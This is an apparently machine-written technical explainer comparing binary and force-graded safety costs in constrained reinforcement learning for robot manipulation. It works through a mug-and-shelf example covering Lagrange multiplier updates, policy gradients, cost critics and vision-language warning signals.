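# Binary and Force-Graded Safety Costs in Constrained Robot Learning

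## What are binary and graded safety costs, and how does a robot learn from them?

A safety cost is a number that records a robot's unsafe behaviour during training, separately from the reward the robot earns for doing its task. Constrained reinforcement learning trains the robot by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within a fixed budget. For a robot that works near people, furniture and crockery, the behaviour to limit is usually some form of contact, which a designer can score in two ways. A binary cost is 1 when a specified event occurs, such as a collision or a force above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A graded cost increases with the force of the contact, its impulse, or how deeply one body presses into another.

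### A mug, a shelf and a budget

Suppose a robot arm has to put a mug on a shelf. Each attempt is an episode, made up of control steps that last 0.05 s here. In each step, the arm's controller reads its sensors and issues a motor command. The rule that turns readings into commands is the policy, now usually a neural network. Each step also yields two numbers, a reward (for instance, for bringing the mug closer to its place) and a cost (for instance, 1 if the forearm is touching the edge of the shelf). *RBGA* (2026), a paper on training robot hands, likewise uses reward for progress on the task and cost for unsafe behaviour.

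The mug has to touch the shelf, so a cost on "any contact" must leave out the contacts that the task requires. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a safety evaluation for simulated manipulation, applies a rule only to tasks that can be done without breaking it. For example, its limit on tilting a held object does not apply when the robot slides a bottle into a wine rack. From here on, the cost covers contact between the arm and the shelf, but not between the mug and the shelf.

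The standard formulation of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of the possible states (where the arm and the mug are, and how they are moving), the possible actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a budget d. Write rₜ and cₜ for the reward and cost at step t, and π for the policy. The two totals of interest are

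R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ]

and the problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among all policies whose expected total cost per episode is at most d. E is the average over episodes, which differ because the mug starts in different places and the policy is partly random. A single episode's total cost can therefore exceed d without breaking the constraint.

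The factor γ, equal to or slightly below 1, discounts later steps. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps into the episode adds only 37% as much to C(π) as the same collision at the start, which is a drawback in a task where most of the contact comes at the end. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) uses undiscounted totals in its experiments, as does the worked example below.

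Ray and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the cost separate from the reward, rather than subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and training the robot as usual. The first is that nobody can work out before training which multiple will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. The second is that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A designer can specify that point with a cost budget but not with a weighted sum of reward and cost.

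Some evidence supports the first objection. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels, compared a policy trained on reward minus cost with one whose penalty weight adapted during training. Both used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The fixed penalty kept the robot within budget in 50% of cases and the adaptive one in 96%. Staying within budget reduced the adaptive method's task performance, and it rarely had the highest reward among the safe methods.

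### How the multiplier enters training

That adaptive weight is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. It turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the objective

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training searches for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier λ that minimizes it. When the policy exceeds the budget, C(π) − d is positive and L falls as λ grows, so minimizing L raises λ. When the policy is under budget, minimizing L lowers λ towards zero, and the reward dominates.

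Solving this max-min problem is equivalent to solving the original one if at least one policy is strictly safe, a condition that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly. A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost is less than the budget. When costs cannot be negative, no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so a budget of zero never meets this condition. The standard argument therefore does not cover the case where an engineer sets d = 0 to rule out all collisions.

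In practice the computer alternates between two updates. It runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and measures the average reward and cost. It adjusts the policy so as to raise R(π) − λC(π), holding λ fixed. Then it adjusts the multiplier:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η (C(πₖ) − d))

Here k is the training round and η is a step size. Suppose the budget is 1, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0. If the first batch has an average cost of 3, λ rises to 0.2. A second batch with an average cost of 2 raises it to 0.3. If the third batch's average cost equals the budget, λ stays at 0.3, and it falls only after a batch below the budget. *CSPO* (2026) describes the classical multiplier as accumulating constraint violation over the iterations, so λ depends on earlier batches as well as the latest one.

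The policy update is simple because reward and cost have the same mathematical form. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as one reason the expected-total constraint is popular. If both totals use the same discount factor, a weighted sum of the totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so the algorithm can treat rₜ − λcₜ as a single reward at each step and proceed as usual. Many implementations also train a cost critic, a second network that predicts the future cost from a given state or action. In one of the methods that Tomilin and colleagues test, the policy learns to choose actions for which the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost is high. If the cost function omits a hazard, the critic cannot predict it and the policy cannot learn to avoid it.

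The scheme extends to several costs. *PPO-EAL* (2026) gives each cost its own budget and multiplier, so an arm could have one multiplier for contact with the shelf and another for straining its joints. It also gives the policy and the multipliers separate learning rates. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same type of Lagrangian to teach collision avoidance to vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a language instruction into motor commands.

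The two updates are the same whether the cost cₜ is a binary value (0 or 1) or a force reading in newtons.

### Force, impulse and penetration depth

The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) treats contact force and energy as a primary basis for defining safety in these tasks. A graded cost needs a quantity of this kind, and the three in common use measure different things.

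Contact force is the push between two bodies, in newtons (N); 10 N is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. A force sensor reports it along three axes, and *PAC-ACT* (2026) combines the readings at every control step into one magnitude, √(fx² + fy² + fz²). The largest value in an episode is the peak force. In that paper's test a policy of a type called ACT had a median peak of 105.4 N against a safety threshold of 60 N. Further training, with a reward term that penalised excessive force, brought the median peak down to 20.74 N. (That is a fixed penalty of the kind that Ray and colleagues criticise, and on this task it worked.)

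Impulse is force summed over time, in newton-seconds (N·s), and for a freely moving body it equals the change in momentum. A push of 120 N for 0.05 s and a push of 12 N for 0.5 s both have an impulse of 6 N·s, so impulse alone is not enough to tell a sharp knock from a gentle lean.

Penetration depth exists because of the way simulators handle contact. Real surfaces deform slightly under load. Many simulators skip the deformation, let the two rigid shapes overlap by a small distance, and compute a force that pushes them apart. Drake's *Compliant Point Contact*, part of the documentation of a robotics simulator, gives the rule as

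F = k x (1 + b ẋ)

where x is the depth of the overlap, k is a stiffness in newtons per metre, ẋ is the speed at which the overlap is growing, and b sets how much energy the contact absorbs. Neither factor can go below zero, so the contact never pulls. If the speed term is negligible, this is a plain spring: force equals stiffness times depth. At 10,000 N/m, a force of 120 N corresponds to an overlap of 12 mm.

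Twelve millimetres is a large overlap compared with Drake's suggested average of around 1 mm for manipulating ordinary household objects. Under the plain spring rule, keeping a 120 N blow within 1 mm would require a stiffness of 120,000 N/m. Stiffer contacts are harder to compute, so the user chooses the stiffness as a compromise. A cost based on depth therefore depends on a setting that has little to do with safety, and the same blow can score 12 or 1. Depth also ignores area, and in Drake's point-contact model two overlaps with very different volumes can have the same depth.

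The spring rule also does not hold in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind both Ray and colleagues' benchmark and CRAX. MuJoCo reports a negative contact distance when bodies overlap, but it finds the force by solving an optimisation problem that also accounts for the other forces on the robot. According to the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, a spring and damper enter this problem only as a reference, and the resulting relation to force is generally non-linear. A force-based cost in MuJoCo is therefore better calculated from the force itself than from the depth multiplied by a constant.

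(The term has a second meaning in the benchmarks. In one CRAX task a walking robot pays a cost that grows as its foot goes deeper into a forbidden patch of ground. Nothing is under compression there, and "penetration" is just a distance inside a marked zone.)

Short impacts are a problem for all three quantities. In episodes where a simulated robot exceeded a force ceiling, Fan and colleagues measured the longest unbroken stretch above it. The median was one control step on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and four on RoboCasa-365's kitchen tasks, both widely used benchmarks. They warn that the MuJoCo physics engine resolves contact once per step, which smooths brief impacts, so the recorded peaks are partly products of the engine. Averaging also smooths impacts, so a 600 N spike lasting 10 ms is recorded as 120 N if the software averages force over a 50 ms step.

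### The cost formulas, and one contact worked through them

Suppose the forearm strikes the edge of the shelf on the way in, and the contact force Fₜ at four successive time steps t is 20, 120, 60 and 10 N. Each step has length Δt = 0.05 s, and the force threshold τ is 50 N. The table gives the cost at each step and the total, which counts against the budget.

| Cost | Formula for cₜ | 20 N | 120 N | 60 N | 10 N | Total |
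| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any contact | 1 if Fₜ > 0, else 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Threshold crossing | 1 if Fₜ > τ, else 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Raw force | Fₜ | 20 | 120 | 60 | 10 | 210 newton-steps |
| Impulse | Fₜ Δt | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 10.5 N·s |
| Hinge | max(0, Fₜ − τ) | 0 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 80 newton-steps |
| Squared hinge | max(0, Fₜ − τ)² | 0 | 4,900 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
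| Clipped hinge, full at 100 N | min(1, max(0, Fₜ − τ) / 50) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The peak force is 120 N, and with a plain spring of 10,000 N/m the deepest penetration is 12 mm.

The first two rows are binary: the cost is 1 if the robot has done the unsafe thing at that step and 0 if not. Ray and colleagues use this kind by default. If the forearm touches the shelf and a neighbouring bowl in the same step, their software can either add the two costs, giving 2, or report a single 1. CRAX adds up contacts over all the hazards in its navigation tasks, so its cost can exceed 1 in a step even though each contact is a yes-or-no event.

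Raw force and impulse are the simplest graded costs. They differ only by the factor Δt, which matters when the control rate changes. If the step is halved to 0.025 s and the physical contact stays the same, the raw-force total doubles to 420 and the any-contact total doubles from 4 to 8, while the impulse stays at 10.5 N·s. A budget in newton-steps or "steps of contact" therefore applies only at the control rate for which it was set.

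Both also assign a cost to harmless contact. The light touches at 20 and 10 N make up 30 of the 210 newton-steps. The hinge cost excludes them because it is zero up to the threshold and equals the excess force above it. It applies the idea of a saturation point to each step, as the budget does to the whole episode. Tomilin and colleagues give binary and hinge costs for a speed limit. When the speed is above the limit, the binary cost is a weight w and the hinge cost is w times the excess speed.

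The squared hinge penalises large excesses much more than small ones. *TACTIC* (Madan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this penalty to predicted contact force above a safe limit, for a robot that uses its whole arm to move a life-size manikin. The system plans its motions ahead instead of learning a policy under a budget, but the same formula can be used as a safety cost in learning.

The clipped hinge rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at a second, more severe level, and stays at 1 above that. Fan and colleagues use it to score finished episodes. They point out that a yes-or-no ceiling of 200 N counts impacts of 201 N and 500 N the same. With their severe level at 400 N, the clipped hinge gives 0.005 for the first and 1 for the second. It also gives 1 for an impact of 400 N, so it separates slight violations from serious ones but does not distinguish between violations at or above the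 severe level. Its known maximum makes it easier to use in theoretical work such as that of Wachi and colleagues, who assume that the cost at each step lies between 0 and 1. Raw force meets that assumption only if the designer chooses a largest possible force and divides by it.

Peak force is missing from the table because it is a property of the whole episode, while a CMDP adds up costs step by step. In *MDPO*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), who train simulated robot hands, get around this by tracking the highest cost so far and counting only the amount by which each step raises that maximum. With force as the cost, the four steps of the example count as 20, 100, 0 and 0, which add up to the peak of 120. The policy needs the running maximum as part of its input because the amount counted for the next blow depends on the hardest one before it.

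A designer can always compute the binary cost from a graded reading, but can't recover the graded reading from the binary cost. Hinge costs of 70 and 10 show that the force crossed the threshold twice, whereas a binary total of 2 doesn't show whether the arm hit the shelf at 51 N or 500 N. The binary cost needs simpler equipment, though. A bumper switch is enough to detect any contact, while a graded cost needs a force sensor or a simulator whose forces are reasonably accurate.

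### Four questions on which the choice turns

Binary and graded costs differ in what the policy can learn from them. If training reduces the 120 N blow to 70 N, the hinge total falls from 80 to 30, but the threshold count stays at 2, so the binary cost does not reflect the improvement. It changes only when the force at some step drops below 50 N or the arm stops hitting the shelf.

The multiplier's update adds up the gap between measured cost and budget. The same contact has a cost of 1.2 under one formula and 5,000 under another, so a step size that suits the first can be very wrong for the second.

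The budget d also has a different meaning under each cost. Under the threshold cost, d = 2 allows an average of two steps per episode above 50 N, a limit that a safety engineer can discuss with a customer. Under the hinge cost, d = 80 allows an average of 80 newton-steps of excess force per episode, which could be one step at 130 N or eighty steps at 51 N.

Safety costs differ in how they weigh severity, meaning how far a violation goes past the threshold. In the example, one step at 120 N has the same total cost as one step at 60 N under the threshold cost, two under raw force, seven under the hinge and 49 under the squared hinge. Each formula sets such a ratio between hard and mild violations, whether or not its designer intended it.

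## Does an all-or-nothing cost give the policy anything to learn from?

PPO and the other policy-gradient algorithms can learn from a binary cost even though its gradient is zero almost everywhere. As in the mug example, a softer blow incurs the same cost until its force drops below the threshold. Neural networks learn by following gradients, but these algorithms use the gradient of the probability that the policy acts in a costly way, not the gradient of the cost itself. That probability changes smoothly even where the cost jumps.

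### The gradient of an expected cost

In the simplest case, the arm can swing past the shelf either fast, which always ends in a contact above 50 N, or slowly, which never does. The fast swing has a cost of 1 and the slow swing a cost of 0. If the policy picks the fast swing with probability p, the expected cost is p, and training can lower p a little at a time. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating policies without losing safety, uses the same idea. An indicator of whether the policy's most probable action is safe is not differentiable, so the paper replaces it with the total probability of the safe actions, which is differentiable.

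The general argument takes three lines. Let θ be the weights of the policy network, ω one whole episode, p_θ(ω) the probability of that episode and C(ω) its total cost. The expected cost is

C(π) = ∫ p_θ(ω) C(ω) dω

A given episode has the same cost whichever policy produced it, so C(ω) does not depend on θ and the derivative falls on p_θ alone. Since ∇p_θ = p_θ ∇log p_θ,

∇C(π) = E[ C(ω) ∇log p_θ(ω) ]

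The probability of an episode is a product: the probability of the starting state, times that of each action, times that of each physical transition. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms contain θ. That leaves

∇C(π) = E[ C(ω) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

This is the score-function formula, also known as REINFORCE. It contains the derivative of the policy network but not of the physics or the cost, which is only a multiplier. Practical algorithms usually weight each action by only the costs that come after it, and PPO uses the ratio of new to old action probabilities instead of the logarithm, but neither change requires the derivative of the cost.

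To apply the formula, suppose each attempt at the shelf produces one contact force F, normally distributed with a mean m that the policy controls and a standard deviation of 10 N from its random actions. The threshold is 50 N. The derivative of log p with respect to m is then (F − m)/100. If m is 50 N and four attempts produce forces of 62, 45, 53 and 38 N, their binary costs are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Subtracting the expected cost of 0.5 reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, and gives 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these by the derivatives (0.12, −0.05, 0.03 and −0.12) gives 0.06, 0.025, 0.015 and 0.06, which average 0.04. The exact answer is 0.0399, though another four attempts would typically miss it by about 0.015. From four binary costs, the policy gets an estimate that lowering the mean force by 1 N cuts the chance of a violation by about four percentage points.

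*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves that the score-function estimate is correct on average even if the cost and the physics are discontinuous, provided that the actions have Gaussian noise, the policy network is smooth, and the costs and dynamics do not grow too fast. The noise is needed because if a policy and its surroundings are deterministic and the result is always a 120 N blow, there is no probability to shift and the cost is flat. With noise, some samples land outside the flat region and show which changes lower the cost.

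### Training that does need a slope

Some methods differentiate the cost. A differentiable simulator computes the next state and how that state would change if the action changed slightly. The computer can then trace how every weight in the policy affects the final cost through the whole episode. The resulting gradient estimates usually vary less than score-function estimates, so training needs fewer episodes.

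Averaging the cost's derivative over samples fails completely when the cost is binary. Suh and colleagues show this using a step function with random noise added to its input. The derivative is zero at every sample, so the average is zero, even though the expected cost has a slope. The variance is also zero, which makes the wrong estimate look precise. A common way to combine this kind of estimate with one computed from cost values alone is to weight each inversely to its variance, which here would put all the weight on the wrong one.

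Replacing the step with a steep ramp is not enough. Suppose the cost rises from 0 to 1 over a band 0.1 N wide around the threshold. With m = 50, about one attempt in 250 lands in the band. The cost's derivative is 10 per newton for that attempt and zero for the others. The average gradient is correct over many attempts, but about four in five batches of 50 contain no attempt in the band and give a gradient of exactly zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

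Researchers disagree about how much this empirical bias matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed the effect. On standard simulated robot tasks, however, a method that controlled variance at each time step did well without any test for discontinuities, and empirical bias seemed to play a minimal role. This suggests that the jumps contact and friction cause in the physics may be less of a problem, but an indicator cost still has a derivative of zero at every sample, however carefully the algorithm handles variance.

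Designers who train through a simulator therefore use costs with a slope. *SNAPO* (2026), a method for optimal control, replaces hard maximums with

½ (a + b + √((a − b)² + 1/k))

where k = 50 sets the sharpness. The paper is explicit about the price: gradients now cross the constraint boundary, but the best solution shifts. A hinge cost smoothed this way is about 0.07 at the threshold, where the true hinge is zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) had to build its own set of differentiable safety tasks because so few existed, and limited position and velocity in them, both of which change continuously as a robot moves.

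Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained a drone to fly between pillars with a Lagrange multiplier and a differentiable simulator. Their cost depends on clearance, the distance to the nearest obstacle surface. With their settings, it is about 0.02 at a clearance of 1 m, 0.37 at 25 cm and just under 1 at the surface, so it has a slope before the drone touches anything. Deep inside an obstacle, it levels off at 2. Over 10,240 simulated flights, the drone always reached its goal, and its centre entered an obstacle in 0.44% of them. On a real drone, the same policy reached all 12 goals of a circuit, with no collisions on 11 legs and an 8 cm intrusion into an obstacle on the other. They compared several graded costs but no binary one, so the results show that a graded cost works here but not how badly a binary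 one would do.

A third family of algorithms trains the policy, or "actor", through a learned critic. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, give the loss that two common examples, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, minimise:

J(π) = E[ −Q_r(s, π(s)) + λ Q_c(s, π(s)) ]

Q_c is the cost critic's prediction for action π(s) in state s, and Q_r is the reward critic's prediction. The policy update uses the slope of Q_c with respect to the action. An all-or-nothing cost can still provide this slope, because a network fitted to zeros and ones is a smooth function that generally rises from actions that seldom led to collisions towards actions that often did.

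The slope is only as accurate as the critic, though. In the shelf example, suppose the 10 N of scatter comes from the surroundings instead of the policy. A perfect critic for the binary cost would then output the probability of exceeding 50 N. When the arm aims at 100 N, the slope of that probability is about 0.00000015 per newton. A fitting error that drifts by 0.001 over 10 N produces a false slope nearly 700 times as large, which may have either sign. For the hinge cost, the true slope there is 1, and an error of similar relative size would hardly matter.

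Without random variation in outcomes, even a perfect critic of an all-or-nothing cost is a step function. In *The problem with DDPG*, Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) used a very simple control problem to show that actor-critic learning can get permanently stuck at a poor solution when the environment is deterministic and rewards are sparse. They analysed rewards, but an actor uses a cost critic in the same way.

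*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) gives an example of an actor failing to learn from a flat critic. In its setup, a safeguard replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so many different unsafe actions have the same outcome and the same value. The trained critic was flat in the direction of the safe actions, and the policy did not reach them in 50 updates. A binary cost can produce a similar plateau without a safeguard, wherever every action the policy tries has a cost of 1.

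Cost critics have other problems too. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute constraint violations in methods that reuse old experience partly to biased estimates of cumulative cost. Liu and colleagues subtract an average offset from the critic's predictions, which they describe as a heuristic correction. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, blame inaccurate critics for the poor results of Lagrangian methods when the budget is close to zero. These findings concern cost critics in general and don't show whether these problems are worse with binary or graded costs.

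### Strong pushes and the last small ones

A gradient can exist and still be too weak to use. The shelf example is simple enough to compare the two costs exactly.

The expected binary cost is the probability that F exceeds 50 N. Its gradient in m is the height of the normal density at the threshold:

φ((m − 50)/10) / 10

where φ is the standard normal density. For the hinge cost, raising m by a small amount raises the excess by that same amount in every attempt above the threshold and changes nothing in the others. Its gradient is therefore the probability of exceeding the threshold.

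| Mean force m | Attempts above 50 N | Gradient, binary cost (per N) | Gradient, hinge cost (N per N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 N | all but 1 in 3.5 million | 0.00000015 | 0.9999997 |
| 50 N | 1 in 2 | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| 20 N | 1 in 740 | 0.00044 | 0.00135 |

The binary cost's gradient peaks at 50 N and is about 270,000 times smaller at 100 N, where the hinge cost's gradient is close to its maximum of 1. A robot that hits the shelf hard every time therefore gets practically no guidance from the binary cost. In a batch of a thousand attempts, every cost is almost certainly 1, so a 90 N blow gets the same cost as a 110 N one. With the hinge cost, 200 attempts are enough to estimate the gradient to within about 10%.

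At 20 N, the binary gradient is 90 times smaller than at the threshold, and the hinge gradient is 370 times smaller. The raw values in the last two columns aren't comparable because their units differ. But if the multipliers are set so that the two weighted gradients are equal at 50 N, the binary one is about four times as large as the hinge one at 20 N, and the hinge one is more than 500,000 times as large as the binary one at 100 N. At 20 N, the hinge gradient also takes about twice as many attempts to estimate with the same relative accuracy, because the few attempts above the threshold differ in how far they exceed it.

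This suggests using a graded cost to get the policy out of deep violation, and a binary cost, or an extra binary term, to remove the last slight violations. However, the binary cost's advantage for slight violations is only a factor of four, which a larger multiplier could make up for. No practical multiplier could make up for the graded cost's advantage of 500,000 in deep violation.

The example overstates the binary cost's weakness, partly because the figure of 270,000 depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 25 N instead of 10 N, the binary gradient at 100 N is still about a seventh of its peak. More noise doesn't always help, though. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, treat a policy's Gaussian noise as a blur applied to the objective. With too little blur the objective stays jagged, and with too much the best solution disappears.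 When a simulated one-legged robot had to learn to stand, training failed at both extremes.

Real contact forces also aren't normally distributed around one mean, because an arm that misses the shelf registers 0 N. A policy can therefore go from 120 N to 0 N by taking a different path, without passing through 60 N. If one attempt in a hundred misses, the binary cost distinguishes it from the rest, and training can make misses more common. The example with a normal distribution fits best where contact is unavoidable and only its force can change, such as when the arm has to press something into place.

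Nor does a small gradient always mean slow learning. Many implementations rescale the cost signal in each batch to a standard spread, which cancels differences in overall size. Rescaling cannot help when every attempt in the batch has the same cost. The policy may also learn its own standard deviation, and at m = 20 N cutting the scatter by one newton lowers either expected cost about three times as much as cutting the mean by one newton. A policy may therefore remove its last violations mainly by becoming more consistent, which also takes away the randomness that its gradient depends on. (All of this concerns noise in the gradient. The multiplier has its own problem with noise in the estimated total cost.)

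### Rare contacts and contacts that look alike

People often call a binary cost "sparse", a word that covers two separate problems.

One problem with an all-or-nothing cost is that contacts are rare. In most steps the arm touches nothing and the cost is 0, whether the forearm is 30 cm from the shelf or 1 cm away and moving fast, so the policy gets no warning before a contact. In the bottom row of the table, only one attempt in 740 produced any cost.

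The other problem is that every contact has a cost of 1, whether it is a scrape or a crash, so the policy cannot learn that a scrape is preferable. The top row of the table shows this.

A cost graded by force distinguishes light collisions from hard ones, but it doesn't make nonzero costs more frequent. Force, impulse and penetration depth are all zero until the bodies touch, and a hinge cost stays at zero until the measured quantity exceeds a threshold. If a robot collides once in a thousand episodes, replacing a collision flag with a force reading helps very little, since the other 999 episodes still have a cost of zero.

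When contacts are rare, the cost should depend on a quantity that changes before the collision. Clearance is the obvious choice, and Tan and colleagues were able to use it because their policy received the position and radius of every obstacle, which a household robot seldom has. Clearance also suits flying better than manipulation. A drone never needs to be near a pillar, but an arm putting a mug on a shelf has to come close to the shelf, so a cost on closeness would penalise the task itself.

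A cost critic also helps, because it learns to predict high cost in the states that led to past collisions. It can learn this from a binary cost, but only after enough collisions have occurred. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) makes the critic easier to train when a policy learns from stored recordings. An expert marks each recorded episode 1 if it contains anything unsafe and 0 if not, and the method spreads that mark over the episode's steps so that the step costs add up to it. The paper proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged, and argues that costs at every step are a better target for the critic than a single mark at the end. Spreading the mark helps identify the steps responsible, but it adds no information about severity, since the total is 1 for both a scrape and a crash. AutoCost, which Huang and colleagues mention, goes further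 and searches automatically for a better cost function.

### Can a vision-language model supply the warning?

A collision is often visible on camera before it happens. Two 2026 studies by the same two researchers tested whether a general-purpose vision-language model could turn camera images into an early-warning signal, and the studies reached opposite conclusions.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence. While a simulated racing car was learning to drive, CLIP compared camera frames with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit a barrier, and with descriptions of safe driving. The safe-driving score added a bonus to the reward. The danger score, averaged over a training round, went into the multiplier's update:

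λ ← λ + η₁ (C − d) + η₂ (v − v₀)

Only the last term is new. In it, v is the average danger score and v₀ is a reference level. The cost was binary, 1 for each step of contact with a barrier, and the budget was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The average danger score was meant to rise before collisions and so increase λ early.

The study reported that the method worked. In one recorded drive, the danger score rose several steps before the cost did. The study also compared the method with PPO and an ordinary multiplier at the "Medium" level in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with other traffic. The share of episodes classed as catastrophes, meaning those with more than four times the budgeted cost, fell from 41% to 26%. The 95% interval for the reduction was 5 to 26 percentage points.

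In their second paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested the warning directly. They took 180 racing episodes from each of two trained policies and asked whether CLIP's scores were higher in the steps just before a contact than in other contact-free steps. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pre-contact step scores higher than a randomly chosen other step, so 0.5 means no information. They tried four scores, each raw and standardised within each episode, at six horizons from 1 to 40 steps ahead. All 96 values fell between 0.149 and 0.497. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 0.512 to 0.614.

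An AUC far below 0.5 can still be informative, since reversing the score would turn 0.149 into 0.851. But standardising within episodes moved the values closer to 0.5, which suggests that much of the difference lay between episodes. The correlation between the danger score and the cost also hardly changed from twenty steps before a contact to ten steps after one, whereas a warning signal should strengthen as the collision approaches.

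The multiplier could not have used a warning, because it responds only to averages over a whole training round, which discard the order of events. Tetteh and Fleming point out that this would be true even with a perfect collision detector. The term also never exceeded 0.005 over 8,572 rounds in 189 training runs, while the typical gap between cost and budget was about 15. Recomputing the multiplier without the term changed λ by at most 0.00036.

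The driving results changed as well. The second paper trained more policies at the hardest level and evaluated them with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for every episode:

| MetaDrive level | Catastrophes, ordinary multiplier | Catastrophes, with CLIP | 95% interval for the change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
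| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |

The gain at the Medium level disappeared, and a new one appeared at the Hard level. Since the multiplier term had almost no effect, the Hard result probably comes from the bonus added to the reward. Some of it may reflect cars that drove less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no task reward, compared with 5.2% without it. In the racing task, no policy completed even one of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes, and average cost rose almost in step with distance travelled, so cars that barely moved incurred little cost.

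A warning must enter the cost at each step to preserve its timing, as clearance does for the drone. The first study included one such comparison, in the racing task, where adding CLIP's danger score to the ordinary cost raised the catastrophe rate from 13% to 20%. This is unsurprising if the score does not rise before collisions.

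## How does the form of the cost affect the Lagrange multiplier?

Each training round updates the multiplier using one number, the average cost minus the budget. The form of the cost determines that number's units, how noisy it is, and how far a single bad episode can shift it.

### One number per round

Suppose the arm hits the shelf in every episode and training reduces the force of the impact over four rounds. The threshold is still 50 N. The budget per episode is 1 step for the threshold cost and 20 newton-steps for the hinge cost, and the multiplier step sizes are 0.1 and 0.001, respectively. Both multipliers start at 0.

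| Round | Forces above 50 N | Threshold cost | λ afterwards | Hinge cost | λ afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 120, 60 | 2 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 70, 55 | 2 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 55 | 1 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.050 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.030 |

In round 2, the hardest impact is 50 N weaker than before. The binary multiplier still rises by the full 0.1, while the graded multiplier barely changes and starts to fall one round earlier than the binary one.

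The multiplier update depends only on the average cost per episode. Suppose two robots each run 100 episodes. The first touches the shelf at 58 N for one step in every episode. The second incurs no cost in 99 episodes and touches the shelf at 850 N for one step in the other. Both have an average hinge cost of 8, so the hinge multiplier changes by the same amount for both. Their average binary costs are 1 and 0.01, so with a budget of 0.5, the binary multiplier rises for the first robot and falls for the second, despite the 850 N contact.

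The policy's gradient uses the individual contacts, and λ only sets how much they weigh against reward. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for steering robots through crowds, notes that the budget term in the Lagrangian is constant and drops out of the policy update. The budget therefore affects the policy only through λ. Some methods train a network that gives each state its own multiplier, so a contact near the shelf can weigh more than one elsewhere. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such networks make the multiplier oscillate more, partly because they can generalise too far and penalise safe states near a hazard.

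### Newtons or kilonewtons

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the multiplier as a ratio between the objective and the constraint, which is hard to interpret when the two are not easily comparable. The units of λ are reward per step above 50 N for the threshold cost and reward per newton-step for the hinge cost.

Multiply the cost and the budget by a constant k. The problem is the same, and the Lagrangian becomes

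R(π) − λ′ (k C(π) − k d)

which has the same best policy as before if λ′ = λ/k. The ideal multiplier is therefore k times smaller. But the plain update now adds ηk(C − d) to λ′, and each unit of λ′ weighs k times as much against the original cost. The penalty on the original cost, kλ′, changes by

η k² (C − d)

per round. Switching from kilonewtons to newtons (k = 1,000) makes the penalty respond a million times faster. With η = 0.01 and a policy 5 newton-steps over budget, the penalty rises by 0.05 per newton-step each round. If the same code reads forces in kilonewtons, it rises by 0.00000005.

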